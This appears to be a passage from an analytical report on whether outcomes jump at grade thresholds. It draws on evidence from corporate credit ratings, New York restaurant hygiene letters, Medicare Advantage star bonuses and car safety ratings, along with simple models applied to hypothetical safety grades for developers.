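Chernenko and Sunderam (2012), in *The Real Consequences of Market Segmentation*, come closest to a full test for a jump. They matched companies just below the investment-grade line with similar companies just above it, and examined what happened when money flowed into or out of high-yield mutual funds, which specialise in speculative-grade bonds. If the line divides investors into separate groups, these flows should affect the companies below it much more than the matched companies above it.

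The flows had an economically significant effect on how much the speculative-grade companies borrowed and invested relative to their matches, especially for companies likely to be short of funds. The effect followed the change of label, not continuous measures of credit quality. Chernenko and Sunderam found no similar effects at other rating boundaries, which makes this much better evidence of a jump than a comparison at the investment-grade line alone.

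Yet the matched companies had similar average investment rates. Suppose companies just above the line invest 10% of their assets every year, while those just below invest 12% in years when money flows into high-yield funds and 8% in years when it flows out. If the two kinds of year are equally common, both groups average 10%. Comparing averages would not show that the companies below the line depend on a different and less stable source of money.

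### Forced sales by insurers

US insurers face limits or higher capital requirements when they hold speculative-grade bonds. A downgrade from investment grade to speculative grade can therefore push many of them to sell the same bond at once, while the rules discourage other insurers from buying it.

Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, studied 1,179 bonds that fell below investment grade between 2001 and 2005. The control group was bonds downgraded from BBB or higher to BBB-, which is also bad news but leaves a bond within investment grade. In the week of the downgrade, insurers' net sales of the bonds that fell below investment grade were almost three times their net sales of the control bonds.

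Prices also differed between the two groups. Ellul and colleagues calculated how far each bond's price moved beyond what interest rates, credit spreads and the stock market would predict. From about two weeks before the downgrade to four weeks after it, the median bond that crossed the investment-grade boundary was down by roughly 10%. The gap between the groups peaked at about 8 percentage points. After 20 weeks, the loss had shrunk to about 2%. The control bonds lost between 3.5% and 3.9% and did not recover.

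The recovery suggests that much of the fall came from hurried selling rather than new information about the companies. Ellul and colleagues also found that insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell. The median loss in the five weeks after the downgrade was over 14% for bonds held by these insurers and under 8% for bonds held by better-capitalised ones. In a later version, *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, they reported that the price effects appeared larger when the insurance industry was in distress and other buyers were short of capital.

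The evidence has some limits. These bonds trade rarely, with a median of 27 trades each over the sample period, so the weekly prices are noisy. The amounts sold were also modest compared with insurers' total holdings. The control group covers only the notch above the line, so the comparison lacks cuts from BB+ to BB. Those cuts would probably force little selling, because the insurers' capital rules treated all bonds from BB+ to BB- alike and insurers held only about 8% of speculative-grade bonds, compared with 34% of investment-grade ones.

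However, the jump in prices was temporary. Ellul and colleagues describe the permanent price change as about the same in both groups, so an analyst who looked only at prices five months after each downgrade would conclude that crossing the investment-grade line was no worse than falling to BBB-.

### Companies on the edge of losing investment grade

Investors who must stay within investment grade may still want the highest yields available there. In *Exorbitant Privilege?*, Acharya, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that this demand gave the riskiest BBB companies an advantage. They classified a company as vulnerable if its score on a measure of financial health was below the historical median for the next lower letter rating, so a vulnerable BBB company scored worse than a typical BB one.

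Vulnerable companies would normally pay more to borrow than healthier companies with the same letter rating. Between 2009 and 2019, vulnerable BB companies paid 0.48 percentage points more on new bonds than other BB companies, but vulnerable BBB companies paid 0.19 points less than other BBB companies. Acharya and colleagues estimate that this saved the vulnerable BBB companies between $43 billion and $120 billion. They attribute the advantage to the Federal Reserve's large purchases of government and mortgage bonds, which lowered their yields and led insurers and investment-grade funds to seek better returns in BBB bonds. From October 2017, when the Federal Reserve was withdrawing this support, the advantage was no longer statistically detectable.

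The rating agencies were also slow to downgrade these companies, especially those that had borrowed to buy another company and promised to repay the debt. Many of the downgrades came at once when the pandemic began. Companies with a combined $320 billion of debt fell from BBB to speculative grade in 2020, and Acharya and colleagues had already classified most of that debt as vulnerable.

This study compares companies with the same letter rating, so it does not measure the step from BBB- to BB+. But the reversal appears only at BBB, which is hard to explain unless many investors treat the investment-grade line as a limit. It also appears only in the bond market. In syndicated loans, which groups of lenders provide jointly, vulnerable BBB companies paid more than their healthier peers, as in every other grade.

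### Which outcomes jump

The evidence for a jump is strongest where an investor's own rules depend on the line, and weakest for companies' total debt.

| Outcome | Finding at the investment-grade line | Comparison with nearby grades | Jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor demand | High-yield fund flows affect companies below the line more than their matches above it (Chernenko and Sunderam) | No similar effect at other boundaries | Yes |
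| Forced sales | Insurers' net sales almost three times as large as after a cut to BBB- (Ellul and colleagues) | Only with the notch above | Probably |
| Yields | A change of index label lowers yields by 0.21 points (Chen and colleagues) | None | The label matters, but the relative size of the step is unclear |
| Leverage | A step of 2.2 points (Wasserbacher and Spindler) | Larger steps further down | No clear jump |

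These findings are compatible. When an insurer sells a bond, the issuer still owes the same amount, but to a different investor. The sale affects the issuer's debt only if it makes new borrowing harder or more expensive, and the issuer may be able to wait until prices recover. The effects of fund flows can also cancel out over several years, as in the example above, and Wasserbacher and Spindler's estimates combine 11 years.

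The differences in yield also add little cost relative to a company's size. For a company with $1 billion of assets and $300 million of debt, an extra 0.39 percentage points on all of its debt would cost $1.17 million a year, or about 0.12% of its assets. Some companies would borrow less, but there is no reason to expect a sudden change in leverage across the whole group.

Managers' caution could hide the importance of the investment-grade boundary. If companies just above and just below it limit their borrowing equally, the difference in leverage between them stays the same. Companies that have just lost investment grade also still carry their old debts, so the BB+ group may have fairly high leverage even while many of its members are paying down debt.

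Kisgen's study of Moody's adjustments suggests that managers near the investment-grade boundary are unusually cautious, but Kemper and Rao's results suggest otherwise. The Moody's study deserves more weight because it follows how companies reacted to specific changes in their position, some of which came from new accounting methods at Moody's rather than from the companies themselves. But it supports a stronger response across several grades around the boundary, which is compatible with a gradual change in leverage.

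## Why some responses jump and others build up

After a downgrade to speculative grade, many insurers sell a bond within weeks, while companies' total debt changes gradually over several notches. Four mechanisms explain much of this difference: readers learn from a grade, rules attach consequences to one particular grade, users choose different minimum grades, and the rated parties plan ahead. Most real responses probably mix all four, but each alone would produce a different pattern.

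### What readers learn from a grade

If a grade only informs people, a one-notch difference should change their behaviour only as much as it changes their estimate of quality. On a fine scale, each notch changes that estimate slightly, so the response is gradual. The steps can be unequal, since a notch near the bottom of the credit scale, where most defaults occur, should matter more to lenders than one near the top. But information alone should not produce a large change in behaviour at a notch where the underlying risk hardly changes.

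The best evidence that grades inform investors comes from a time when no rule used them. In 1909 John Moody published letter grades for railroad bonds. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, compared bonds with the same letter. When a bond's letter was worse than its market yield had implied, its yield rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points relative to the others. Moody had worked mostly from accounts that were already public, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that his letters helped by making complicated data easy to read. The letters made little difference to railroads with leading investment bankers on their boards, perhaps because investors already trusted those railroads.

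Within a few months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds with the same letter grade and recommending trades based on the differences in yield. Investors had begun to treat all bonds with the same letter grade as equally risky. The number of grades on a scale matters for the shape of the response, because each step has to convey more when there are fewer grades.

### What happened when Moody's added notches

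Moody's used letter grades without numbers for 73 years. On April 26, 1982, it added numbers to the letters, so that a company rated Baa, for example, became Baa1, Baa2 or Baa3 (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999, *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*). The change makes a good natural experiment because Moody's did not announce it in advance, applied it to all bonds at once and was not reacting to any change in the companies' risks (Kliger and Sarig, 2000, *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*).

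Kliger and Sarig found that when the new grade was better than investors expected, the company's debt rose in value and its shares fell, leaving the value of the whole company unchanged. Option prices also implied that its shares would be less volatile. Worse-than-expected grades had the opposite effects. Shareholders keep whatever is left after lenders are paid, while lenders bear part of the loss if the company does badly, so news that a company is less risky benefits lenders at the shareholders' expense. Liu and colleagues also found a significant change in yields on the bonds that the refinement moved down.

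The new notches also affected what companies did. *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* (Tang, 2009) finds that borrowing costs fell for companies the refinement moved up, relative to those it moved down, even though earlier yields had partly predicted which way each company would move. The companies that moved up then issued more debt, relied more on debt relative to shares, invested more, built up less cash and grew faster.

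Because Moody's only subdivided its existing letters, no company crossed the investment-grade line that day. Investors and managers responded to differences that a rule based on investment grade ignored, which supports a gradual response. However, Bernstein and colleagues object that such studies can't separate the effects of information from the effects of rules. A company newly labelled Baa3 was visibly one notch from speculative grade, and investors may have worried about a future forced sale rather than a higher chance of default. Comparing companies near the line with those far from it could test this. If the new notches had affected a company rated A as much as one rated Baa, fear of the investment-grade line would be a poor explanation.

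### Rules tied to one grade

If a response comes from a rule that refers to a single grade, the whole change should occur at that grade and none anywhere else, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from information. The rule applies in the same way whether the next notch down is slightly riskier or much riskier.

Credit markets have more than one grade at which the rules for investors change. *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014) reports that US regulators began requiring banks to value low-rated bonds at market prices in 1931, and that later rules on capital and margin lending often favoured AAA bonds. It describes two divisions in the corporate bond market, one at the investment-grade boundary and one at a "high-grade" boundary around AAA. We should therefore expect two jumps. The size of each should depend on how many investors the rules affect and how much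 money those investors manage. Even a strict rule would barely change the total response if it applied to very few investors.

### A model with 100 buyers

As the even series of invented responses illustrated, buyers with different minimum grades can together produce a gradual response. A small model shows how many of them must share a minimum before a jump appears. Number the grades upward from the worst, and let

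R(g) = I(g) + S(g),

where R(g) is the percentage of buyers willing to buy from a developer with grade g, I(g) is the information effect and S(g) is the percentage of buyers whose minimum grade is g or lower. The step from one grade to the next is then the extra information effect plus the percentage of buyers whose minimum is exactly the new grade.

Suppose there are 100 buyers and seven grades. Twenty buyers have no fixed minimum grade and judge each developer for themselves. Two of them would buy at grade 1, and two more would buy with each grade above that. The other 80 have fixed minimums. In the first case, all 80 require at least grade 4. In the second, their minimums are spread evenly over grades 2 to 6, with 16 buyers at each, so the average minimum is still 4.

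| Grade | Information effect | Total if 80 buyers require grade 4 | Step | Total if minimums are spread | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | | 2 | |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 38 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 88 | 82 | 56 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 2 | 74 | 18 |
| 6 | 12 | 92 | 2 | 92 | 18 |
| 7 | 14 | 94 | 2 | 94 | 2 |

The total starts at 2 and ends at 94 whether the minimums are shared or spread. The step onto grade 4 is 41 times as large as the steps on either side of it when the minimum is shared, but the same size as those steps when the minimums are spread.

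A jump can occur even if buyers don't all require the same grade. If 40 of the 80 buyers require grade 4 and the other 40 are spread over grades 2 to 6, a developer gains 50 buyers by reaching grade 4, compared with 10 at the grade just below or above. If only 10 buyers share the minimum and 70 are spread out, the gain is 26 compared with 16, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. So a government or an insurer that wants a strong incentive at one grade needs a fairly large part of the market to use that grade as its minimum. A buyer with an unusual minimum makes the total response smoother.

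The model counts every buyer equally, although one very large customer can create a jump on its own. It also assumes that rules don't change the information effect, but buyers who can satisfy a rule by checking for a pass may stop reading the rest of the grade, which would reduce the rewards for moving from 4 to 5. Bernstein and colleagues describe something similar in credit markets, where investors have little incentive to assess highly rated bonds themselves because everyone relies on the ratings.

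### Aiming above the threshold

The discussion so far has treated grades as fixed, but a company that knows the threshold can keep a margin above it, or work to get back over it after a downgrade. The size of the margin it wants depends on how well it can predict its next grade.

Suppose a developer's safety work currently merits grade 2, each additional grade costs $1 million, and passing at grade 4 is worth $10 million to the developer. If the grader never makes mistakes, the developer aims for exactly grade 4, because a higher grade would cost more and bring no further benefit. Now suppose the published grade is correct 60% of the time, one grade too low 20% of the time and one grade too high 20% of the time.

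| Grade aimed for | Chance of passing without errors | Chance of passing with errors | Expected gain from the last grade, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | $2 million |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | $6 million |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | $2 million |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | $0 |

Because ratings can be wrong, the expected value of the $10 million reward rises in three smaller steps, at grades 3, 4 and 5. Moving from grade 4 to 5 now adds $2 million in expected value and costs $1 million, so the developer aims for grade 5. If each grade cost $3 million, the developer would stop at 4.

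Suppose there are 50 developers of each kind. Without errors, all 100 would have grade 4. With errors, the published grades look like this:

| Published grade | Aimed for 4 | Aimed for 5 | Average aim | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 4.00 | No |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 4.25 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 4.75 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 5.00 | Yes |

These developers' safety work differs only slightly between grades 3 and 4, and more between grades 4 and 5. Yet without the threshold, none of them would have gone beyond level 2. Their right to sell to customers who require a pass still jumps at grade 4, because it depends on the published grade, while their safety work depends on the grade they aimed for.

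Adding developers that ignore the threshold doesn't change this much. Suppose another 50 would have to pay $5 million per grade and therefore stay at level 2. The average level aimed for by developers with published grades 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 becomes 2, 3, 4.25, 4.75 and 5, respectively. The step from grade 3 to grade 4 is now 1.25, only slightly larger than the step of 1 before it. Without errors, there would be a complete break, with 50 developers at grade 2, 100 at grade 4 and none at grade 3.

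This may be part of the reason why credit researchers find jumps in who holds a bond but not in how much its issuer owes. Livingston and Zhou (2019), in *Split Bond Ratings and Information Opacity Premiums*, found that a new bond on which rating agencies differed by one notch paid 0.05 percentage points more than a similar bond on which they agreed. The premium was 0.15 points for two notches and 0.20 for three, and it was higher in recessions. A one-notch disagreement therefore costs little on average, and a company that wants a margin above a threshold is probably more concerned about the consequences of the lower grade falling below it.

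Credit ratings also change more slowly than credit quality. In *What's in the Trend*, Panaretou, Pawlina and Zhai (2022) model neighbouring grades as overlapping ranges, so a company can fall somewhat below the normal standard for its grade before it is downgraded, and must rise somewhat above it to be upgraded. Earlier studies they review put the necessary change at about 1.25 to 2 notches. Panaretou and colleagues also found that, between 1985 and 2015, upgrades became harder to get while the standard for downgrades stayed about the same.

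Ratings that change slowly affect a company's margin in two opposing ways. A company that already has the grade it needs can keep a smaller margin, because its finances can weaken a little before it loses the grade. But losing the grade does more harm, because to regain it the company must improve by more than it slipped, and that is a reason to keep a larger margin. Panaretou and colleagues cite evidence that the companies most affected by stricter rating standards borrowed less and held more cash, as one would expect from companies trying to protect or recover a grade.

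The example assumes that the grader's errors are frequent and that the developer can't influence them. If grades were very predictable, or if developers could appeal and retest until they passed, more developers would score just above the threshold. Researchers look for this bunching in other sectors with pass marks, such as restaurants and health insurance.

### Why graders use so few grades

Many graders report only a pass, even when they have measured quality more precisely. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) argues that this can give the public more information than reporting exact scores, because companies that expect mediocre scores won't apply if those scores will be published.

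In the simplest example, companies' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each company knows its own quality, and applying for certification costs it c. Buyers see the result and estimate each company's quality, assuming that a company without a certificate has the average quality of all companies without one. A company's reward is the buyers' estimate of its quality, minus c if it applied.

If the certifier publishes exact scores, only companies above some quality x apply. The average company without a certificate has quality x/2. A company with quality exactly x is indifferent between applying and not applying when x − c = x/2, where c is the cost of applying, so x = 2c. At a cost of 0.4, only companies above 0.8 apply, and buyers learn very little about the other 80%. A pass mark at 0.5 attracts half of all companies, because buyers treat a company that barely passes as an average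 passing company, with a quality of 0.75.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure how poorly informed buyers are by the average squared error of their estimates. They also consider an "honors" scheme, which reports a plain pass for middling companies and exact scores for the best. At a cost of 0.4, their formulas give:

| Scheme | Companies that apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Best 20% | 0.043 |
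| Pass mark at 0.5 | Best 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact scores from 0.8 | Best 60% | 0.011 |

Exact scores beat a simple pass mark when applying is cheap. In this example, the pass mark becomes better once the cost exceeds about 0.31. More generally, Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme is always either pass/fail or honors if buyers start with the same expectations about every company. If buyers already expect more from some companies than others, several letter grades can be best. A company with a poor reputation may find it worth paying for a low pass that would be worthless to a company with a good one.

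These results qualify the prediction that information produces a gradual response. With a pass mark at 0.5, buyers estimate the quality of a company at 0.49 to be 0.25 and that of a company at 0.51 to be 0.75. Their estimates of two nearly identical companies differ by half the scale, even though no rule requires anyone to buy from the one that passed. If every company had to accept one of seven equally wide grades, each step would move the estimate by only about 0.14. In a voluntary scheme, there must also be a jump between no certificate and the lowest one, because the companies at the bottom would not apply unless the difference was worth at least the cost of applying.

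Real labels seem to fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. In the US, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. But five mandatory labels is a very small sample, and governments may prefer detailed labels for other reasons.

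The theory also assumes that a company can't change its quality, that the certifier measures it perfectly and that the certifier cares only about informing buyers. The first assumption is a serious limitation for safety ratings, which are partly meant to make developers improve. Under a simple pass mark, a company at 0.51 gains nothing from reaching 0.9, and the model doesn't count this as a loss. Bernstein and colleagues also object that Moody's 1909 grades were coarse even though he used mostly public data, didn't charge the railroads and didn't need to persuade them to take part.

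Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, offer an explanation less flattering to the grader. In their model, a rating agency cares about both investors and the companies it rates, so it wants to inflate its ratings, but only slightly. Wide grades make a small exaggeration impossible. Suppose an agency wants to add 3 points to every company's score out of 100. If it publishes exact scores, it can do so, and investors have reason to doubt the scores. If each grade covers 20 points and investors read it as the middle of its range, moving a company from the middle of one grade to the next overstates its quality by 20 points, which is more than the agency wants.

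Goel and Thakor conclude that coarse ratings arise even when they make people worse off overall, and that competition between agencies can make ratings coarser. Their argument depends on investors being unable to check the agency's claims directly. If buyers could see the test results behind each score, the agency would have less room to exaggerate and finer grades would be easier to believe. Investors' reaction to Moody's 1982 refinement suggests that they did not dismiss the extra notches as exaggeration, although the refined scale was still fairly coarse.

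Economists also disagree about whether coarse ratings are harmful. Huang and Winton (2017) model borrowers who might refuse to repay, and whose ratings rise and fall over time to give them a reason to repay. The best rating system in that model is coarse. Someone designing a safety rating therefore can't assume that either more or fewer notches are always better.

### When a rule changes the grade itself

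A rule tied to a grade also gives people a reason to want that grade regardless of how well it reflects quality. In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013), ratings inform investors and determine how regulators treat those investors. Investors will pay extra for a bond that satisfies a rule, even if they learn nothing new from the rating. If this advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by giving high ratings than by investigating the companies.

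In Opp and colleagues' model, rules favouring high ratings always increase the volume of highly rated securities. They can make ratings more or less informative, depending on the quality of the companies seeking ratings, how complex their securities are and what alternatives those companies have. Ahmed's work shows that alternatives matter because an agency that rates everyone generously may lose its best customers if good companies can borrow from banks that examine them directly. Ahmed found that ratings became more informative for affected companies after two events that made bank loans more available relative to bonds: the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1989 and a US banking reform in 1994.

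There is some direct evidence of ratings inflation. In 1975 the SEC gave selected agencies a special status and increased the use of their ratings in regulation. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compares companies that received the same rating before and after this change. Those rated Baa afterwards were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade later. But the SEC's action also made it harder for new agencies to compete, so the comparison can't show how much of the inflation came from the rules. Panaretou and colleagues found, however, that standards for upgrades became stricter after 1985, although regulators still relied heavily on ratings. Rules that depend on ratings therefore create pressure to inflate them, but other influences may outweigh that pressure.

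Grade inflation around a threshold can also move the response to a different grade. Suppose that ten developers have grade 3, ten have grade 4 and ten have grade 5, with average safety scores of 30, 40 and 50. If the grader leniently raises the best five developers at grade 3, whose average score is 33, to grade 4, the averages become 27, 37.7 and 50. A bare pass is now weaker evidence of safety, and the gap between the average scores at grades 4 and 5 has grown from 10 points to 12.3. Buyers who notice may raise their own minimum to 5, even though the official threshold stays at 4.

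## Grades with a pass mark in restaurants, health insurance and car safety

If jumps come mainly from rules tied to one grade, they should be easy to find where reaching that grade brings money or legal privileges, and rare where grades only inform buyers. Three grading schemes outside finance allow a rough test. A New York restaurant with an A for hygiene gets a better sign in its window and fewer inspections. A US health insurer with four stars gets a large government bonus. A car maker with five safety stars benefits mainly from good publicity.

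In each scheme, the grader converts a detailed score into one of a few grades, so two nearly identical scores on either side of a grade boundary can lead to quite different results. The difference at a boundary counts as a jump only if it is much larger than the differences at neighbouring boundaries.

### Restaurant hygiene letters in New York

New York inspectors give a restaurant points for each violation, so a low score is good. Since July 2010, 0 to 13 points has earned an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. *Impact of a Letter-Grade Program on Restaurant Sanitary Conditions and Diner Behavior*, by Wong, McKelvey and colleagues, describes how the city grades and reinspects restaurants. A restaurant that scores 13 or less on its first, unannounced inspection gets an A immediately, and its next round of inspections comes 11 to 13 months later. One that scores 14 gets no letter yet. An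 inspector returns, typically within a month according to the NYC Health Department, and the second score determines the letter. Even if that letter is an A, the next round comes after only five to seven months. A restaurant that receives a B or C can display a "grade pending" card until it has had a chance for a hearing.

One extra point therefore hurts a restaurant much more at 13 than at 10, and scores bunch at 13. barfblog's *Are NYC health inspectors inflating restaurant grades?* (2014) reports that Ben Wellington, who taught city planning at Pratt, counted about three times as many scores of 13 as of 14. Owners can't easily aim for exactly 13, because they don't know when an inspector will come or what the inspector will notice. The inspector knows the running total and can ignore a minor fault, so leniency probably explains most of the bunching.

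Wong and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores to estimate the effect of the irregularities around the grade limits. They estimated that without these irregularities, 27.4% of first inspections since 2010 would have scored in the A range, instead of 30.7%. The irregularities therefore account for about one in nine A-range scores.

Most of the improvement in hygiene scores seems to be real, however. Wong and colleagues analysed inspections of 43,448 restaurants between 2007 and 2013. The share with an A-range score on their latest first inspection was 31% just before grading began and 46% three years later. If one in nine of the A-range scores in 2013 was surplus and none in 2010 were, the rise shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 10. Scores also improved far from the A limit, which favours at the limit can't explain. The median fell from 20 points to 17, and the share of restaurants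 with 40 points or more fell from 14% to 9%.

But the study had no comparison city, and New York changed its inspection schedule and fines at the same time, so the letter grades may have caused only part of the improvement.

The letter in the window is also less informative than the first inspection score. In 2013, 45% of the restaurants that needed a second inspection earned an A on it. Including those that passed the first time, about 70% of restaurants qualified for an A, many of them only when they knew an inspector was coming back.

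New York offers good evidence of a jump in how inspectors score, but not in where people eat. In a 2012 telephone survey of 511 adults, 81% had seen the grade cards, and 88% of those said they considered them when choosing where to eat. Only 22% of the people contacted responded, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. The survey also didn't compare the step from B to A with the step from C to B. *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* (Kang, 2015) found that both an A and a better inspection score went with higher ratings from diners for food, service, price and decor. Hygiene inspectors don't score decor, so perhaps well-run restaurants do better at everything.

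### The four-star bonus in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for retired and disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the cover. Each contract is a group of plans from one insurer, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, rates it from one to five stars in half-star steps.

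Since 2012, the rating has also affected how much the insurer receives. Insurers bid against a benchmark amount, which is 5% higher for contracts with four stars or more, or 10% higher in some counties. If the benchmark were $1,000 a month per member, a 5% increase for 50,000 members would be worth up to $30 million a year. One insurer claimed that getting 3.5 stars instead of 4 on a single contract cost it $375 million in bonuses, according to AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026).

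The agency rounds scores to the nearest half star, so the threshold for four stars is actually 3.75. Zarabozo (2018) called this a "cliff" followed by a "plateau" in *Examining the Medicare Advantage quality bonus program*, a presentation for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Above four stars, insurers gain only a slightly larger share of the savings when they bid below the benchmark and, at five stars, some publicity and the right to enrol people all year round. Decarolis and Guglielmo (2017) found that this right raised enrolment in five-star plans, as one would expect from a legal advantage tied to one grade.

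Enrolment could also jump at four stars if insurers spent the bonus on lower premiums or extra benefits. Li and Doshi (2016), in *Impact of Medicare Advantage Prescription Drug Plan Star Ratings on Enrollment*, tracked contracts from 2009 to 2015. A contract's enrolment did not change significantly in the year its rating changed. But once the bonuses began, an extra star brought 11,337 more members the following year, about half the average contract's enrolment. Before the bonuses, the estimate was 692 and not statistically significant. Separate drug plans, which had star ratings but never bonuses, showed no effect in either period.

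This is good evidence that money mattered more than information, but not that enrolment jumps at four stars. Li and Doshi assumed that every star had the same effect. There was also no strict four-star line to test for most of the bonus years in the study. From 2012 to 2014, a temporary scheme paid bonuses to nearly all contracts, including many with fewer than four stars, according to *Replacing the Medicare Advantage quality bonus program* (2020) by MedPAC, the commission that Zarabozo was addressing.

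Vatter (2021), in *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, estimated how stars affected people choosing a Medicare Advantage plan for the first time. Compared with having no rating, three stars raised the chance that a person would choose a plan by 0.1 percentage points, four stars by 0.7 and five stars by 1.2. These effects are large relative to the average plan's 1.58% chance of being chosen. The estimates show no jump at four stars, since the steps from three to four and from four to five are almost equal. But Vatter counted plans with 3.5 stars as four-star plans, which groups plans with and without the bonus and could hide a jump between them.

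### Mergers that raised ratings

There is clearer evidence that insurers merged contracts to reach the four-star bonus level. An insurer could once merge a lower-rated contract into a higher-rated one and keep the higher rating for both. MedPAC estimates that slightly over 4 million members moved into bonus-level contracts this way between 2014 and 2018. A 2018 law then required the agency to average the results of merged contracts from 2020. MedPAC found no such mergers at the end of 2019, which is hard to explain if insurers had been merging contracts for other reasons.

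Members gained little from the higher ratings. In *The Relationship Between Medicare Advantage Star Ratings and Enrollee Experience*, Meyers, Rahman and colleagues (2021) compared survey answers from 21,405 members of merged contracts with those of 345,897 other members. A higher rating had no significant effect on 23 of 27 measures of health and experience. Of the other four, two improved and two got worse; for example, members were less likely to give customer service the top score.

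The study shows how much a rating can rise with hardly any change in what people experience. It does not show that stars are meaningless in general, because a merger can change a contract's rating without changing its doctors, benefits or staff, and the study followed members for only a year.

Other responses involved more than paperwork. Vatter found that when the agency added new measures to the ratings, such as breast cancer screening rates, insurers made real and substantial improvements on them, especially if they risked a low score. These improvements were not limited to contracts near four stars. However, in *Performance Pay in Insurance Markets*, Fioretti and Wang (2023) found that higher-rated insurers responded to the bonuses by varying premiums between counties to attract healthier members, which can let an insurer profit from its rating without improving anyone's care.

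### Car safety stars, and insurance stars before the bonus

Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, and its US government counterpart award new cars up to five stars. A car needs no stars to be sold legally, because separate regulations set the minimum standard. Makers and buyers should therefore respond gradually, star by star.

Car makers also face tests that get harder over time. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult occupants in 2005, but an updated version got zero when Euro NCAP tested it in 2017. By then the ratings also covered driver aids such as automatic emergency braking, which the Punto lacked. The US programme introduced harder tests from the 2011 model year. A maker that stops improving eventually loses its stars, so even a top-rated maker has a reason to keep improving. But the Punto's fall does not show how sales change from one star to the next, so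 cars provide much weaker evidence on jumps than restaurants or insurance.

Something similar happened to insurance stars. Vatter calculated that about 60% of plans would have had at least four stars in 2019 if the agency had kept its 2011 scoring method. The actual share was 40%, so the change hid some of the improvement in quality.

Vatter's theory also covers car safety ratings. If buyers can see only whether a car has five stars, the maker gains nothing from extra spending that leaves the car just short of five, so it either reaches the threshold or does the minimum. With a detailed score, the maker could stop wherever its profits were highest, which might be less safe than buyers would like. Vatter's model lets companies change their quality, unlike Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model of voluntary certificates. It implies that makers may aim for a threshold even if no law or bonus depends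 on it. For Medicare Advantage, Vatter's preferred scale combines most of the low grades and distinguishes more finely among the high ones. He estimates that it would make each person better off by $669 a year.

Medicare Advantage provides the best test of star ratings that only inform consumers, because the agency published overall ratings for three years before any bonus depended on them. Darden and McCarthy (2015), in *The Star Treatment*, compared contracts just above and just below each star cutoff, where quality should differ little. In the first year, people avoided low-rated plans more than they sought out high-rated ones, but there was no significant effect in the second year.

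Insurers reacted more strongly than their customers. In *Supply-Side Responses to Public Quality Ratings*, McCarthy and Darden (2017) used the same kind of comparison and found that insurers raised monthly premiums by over $26 more for contracts just above the limits for 3.5 and 4 stars than for those just below. No rule required the increases and no bonus was available, so a coarse grade can change prices abruptly through information alone. However, premiums rose at two neighbouring limits, which suggests a series of steps along the scale rather than a special jump at four stars.

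### A large bonus without an obvious pile-up

CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026) lists more contracts at 3.5 stars than at four, despite the large amount of money at stake. The last column of the table below divides each grade's share of members by its number of contracts, then averages the result over the 2024 to 2027 ratings. The table omits the one contract with two stars.

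| Stars | Contracts, 2027 | Share of members, 2027 (%) | Share of members per contract, 2024–2027 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 31 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 124 | 8.8 | 0.06 |
| 3.5 | 164 | 19.7 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 108 | 35.8 | 0.28 |
| 4.5 | 65 | 32.7 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.3 | 0.17 |

In all four years, 3.5 stars was the most common grade. Contracts with four stars were on average twice as large as those with 3.5, but the step from 4 to 4.5 stars was just as big. This resembles the "bent" series in the invented examples. The largest step was at the four-star threshold in 2024, the 3.5-star threshold in 2025 and the 4.5-star threshold in 2026. These figures count members before they could react to the new rating, so they reflect earlier ratings, old mergers and insurers' decisions about where to focus.

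Rounding could still hide some bunching. A four-star contract can have any score between 3.75 and 4.25, so the table would not show an excess at 3.76. Anderson, Satpathy-Horton and Meiselbach (2026), in *Social Risk Adjustment and Bonus Eligibility in Medicare Advantage Star Ratings*, report that many contracts are close to the line on either side. They also estimate that a small adjustment for members' income and disability lifted 156 of 339 contracts into bonus status in at least one year. But they subtracted the adjustment from the rounded rating. A contract with a published rating of 4.0 and an adjustment of 0.05 would count as lifted from 3.95, although 3.95 rounds to four anyway. The estimate could therefore easily be much too high, though they call it conservative.

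Insurers may also find it hard to hit the target. The agency recalculates the limits for each measure every year from the insurers' own results, so a contract can lose a star without getting worse. *Fluctuating Star Ratings and Medicare Advantage Bonuses* (Anderson and Meiselbach, 2025) followed 552 contracts for an average of eight years. Almost three-quarters reached four stars at some point, but the average contract had four or more in only 42% of its years and crossed the four-star line 1.6 times. *Humana soars, Alignment plummets in 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that at Humana, a large insurer, the share of members in plans with at least four stars rose from 41% to 93% in a single year. With ratings this unstable, a careful insurer would want a margin above 3.75, which may help explain why so many members are in contracts with 4.5 stars despite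 the plateau.

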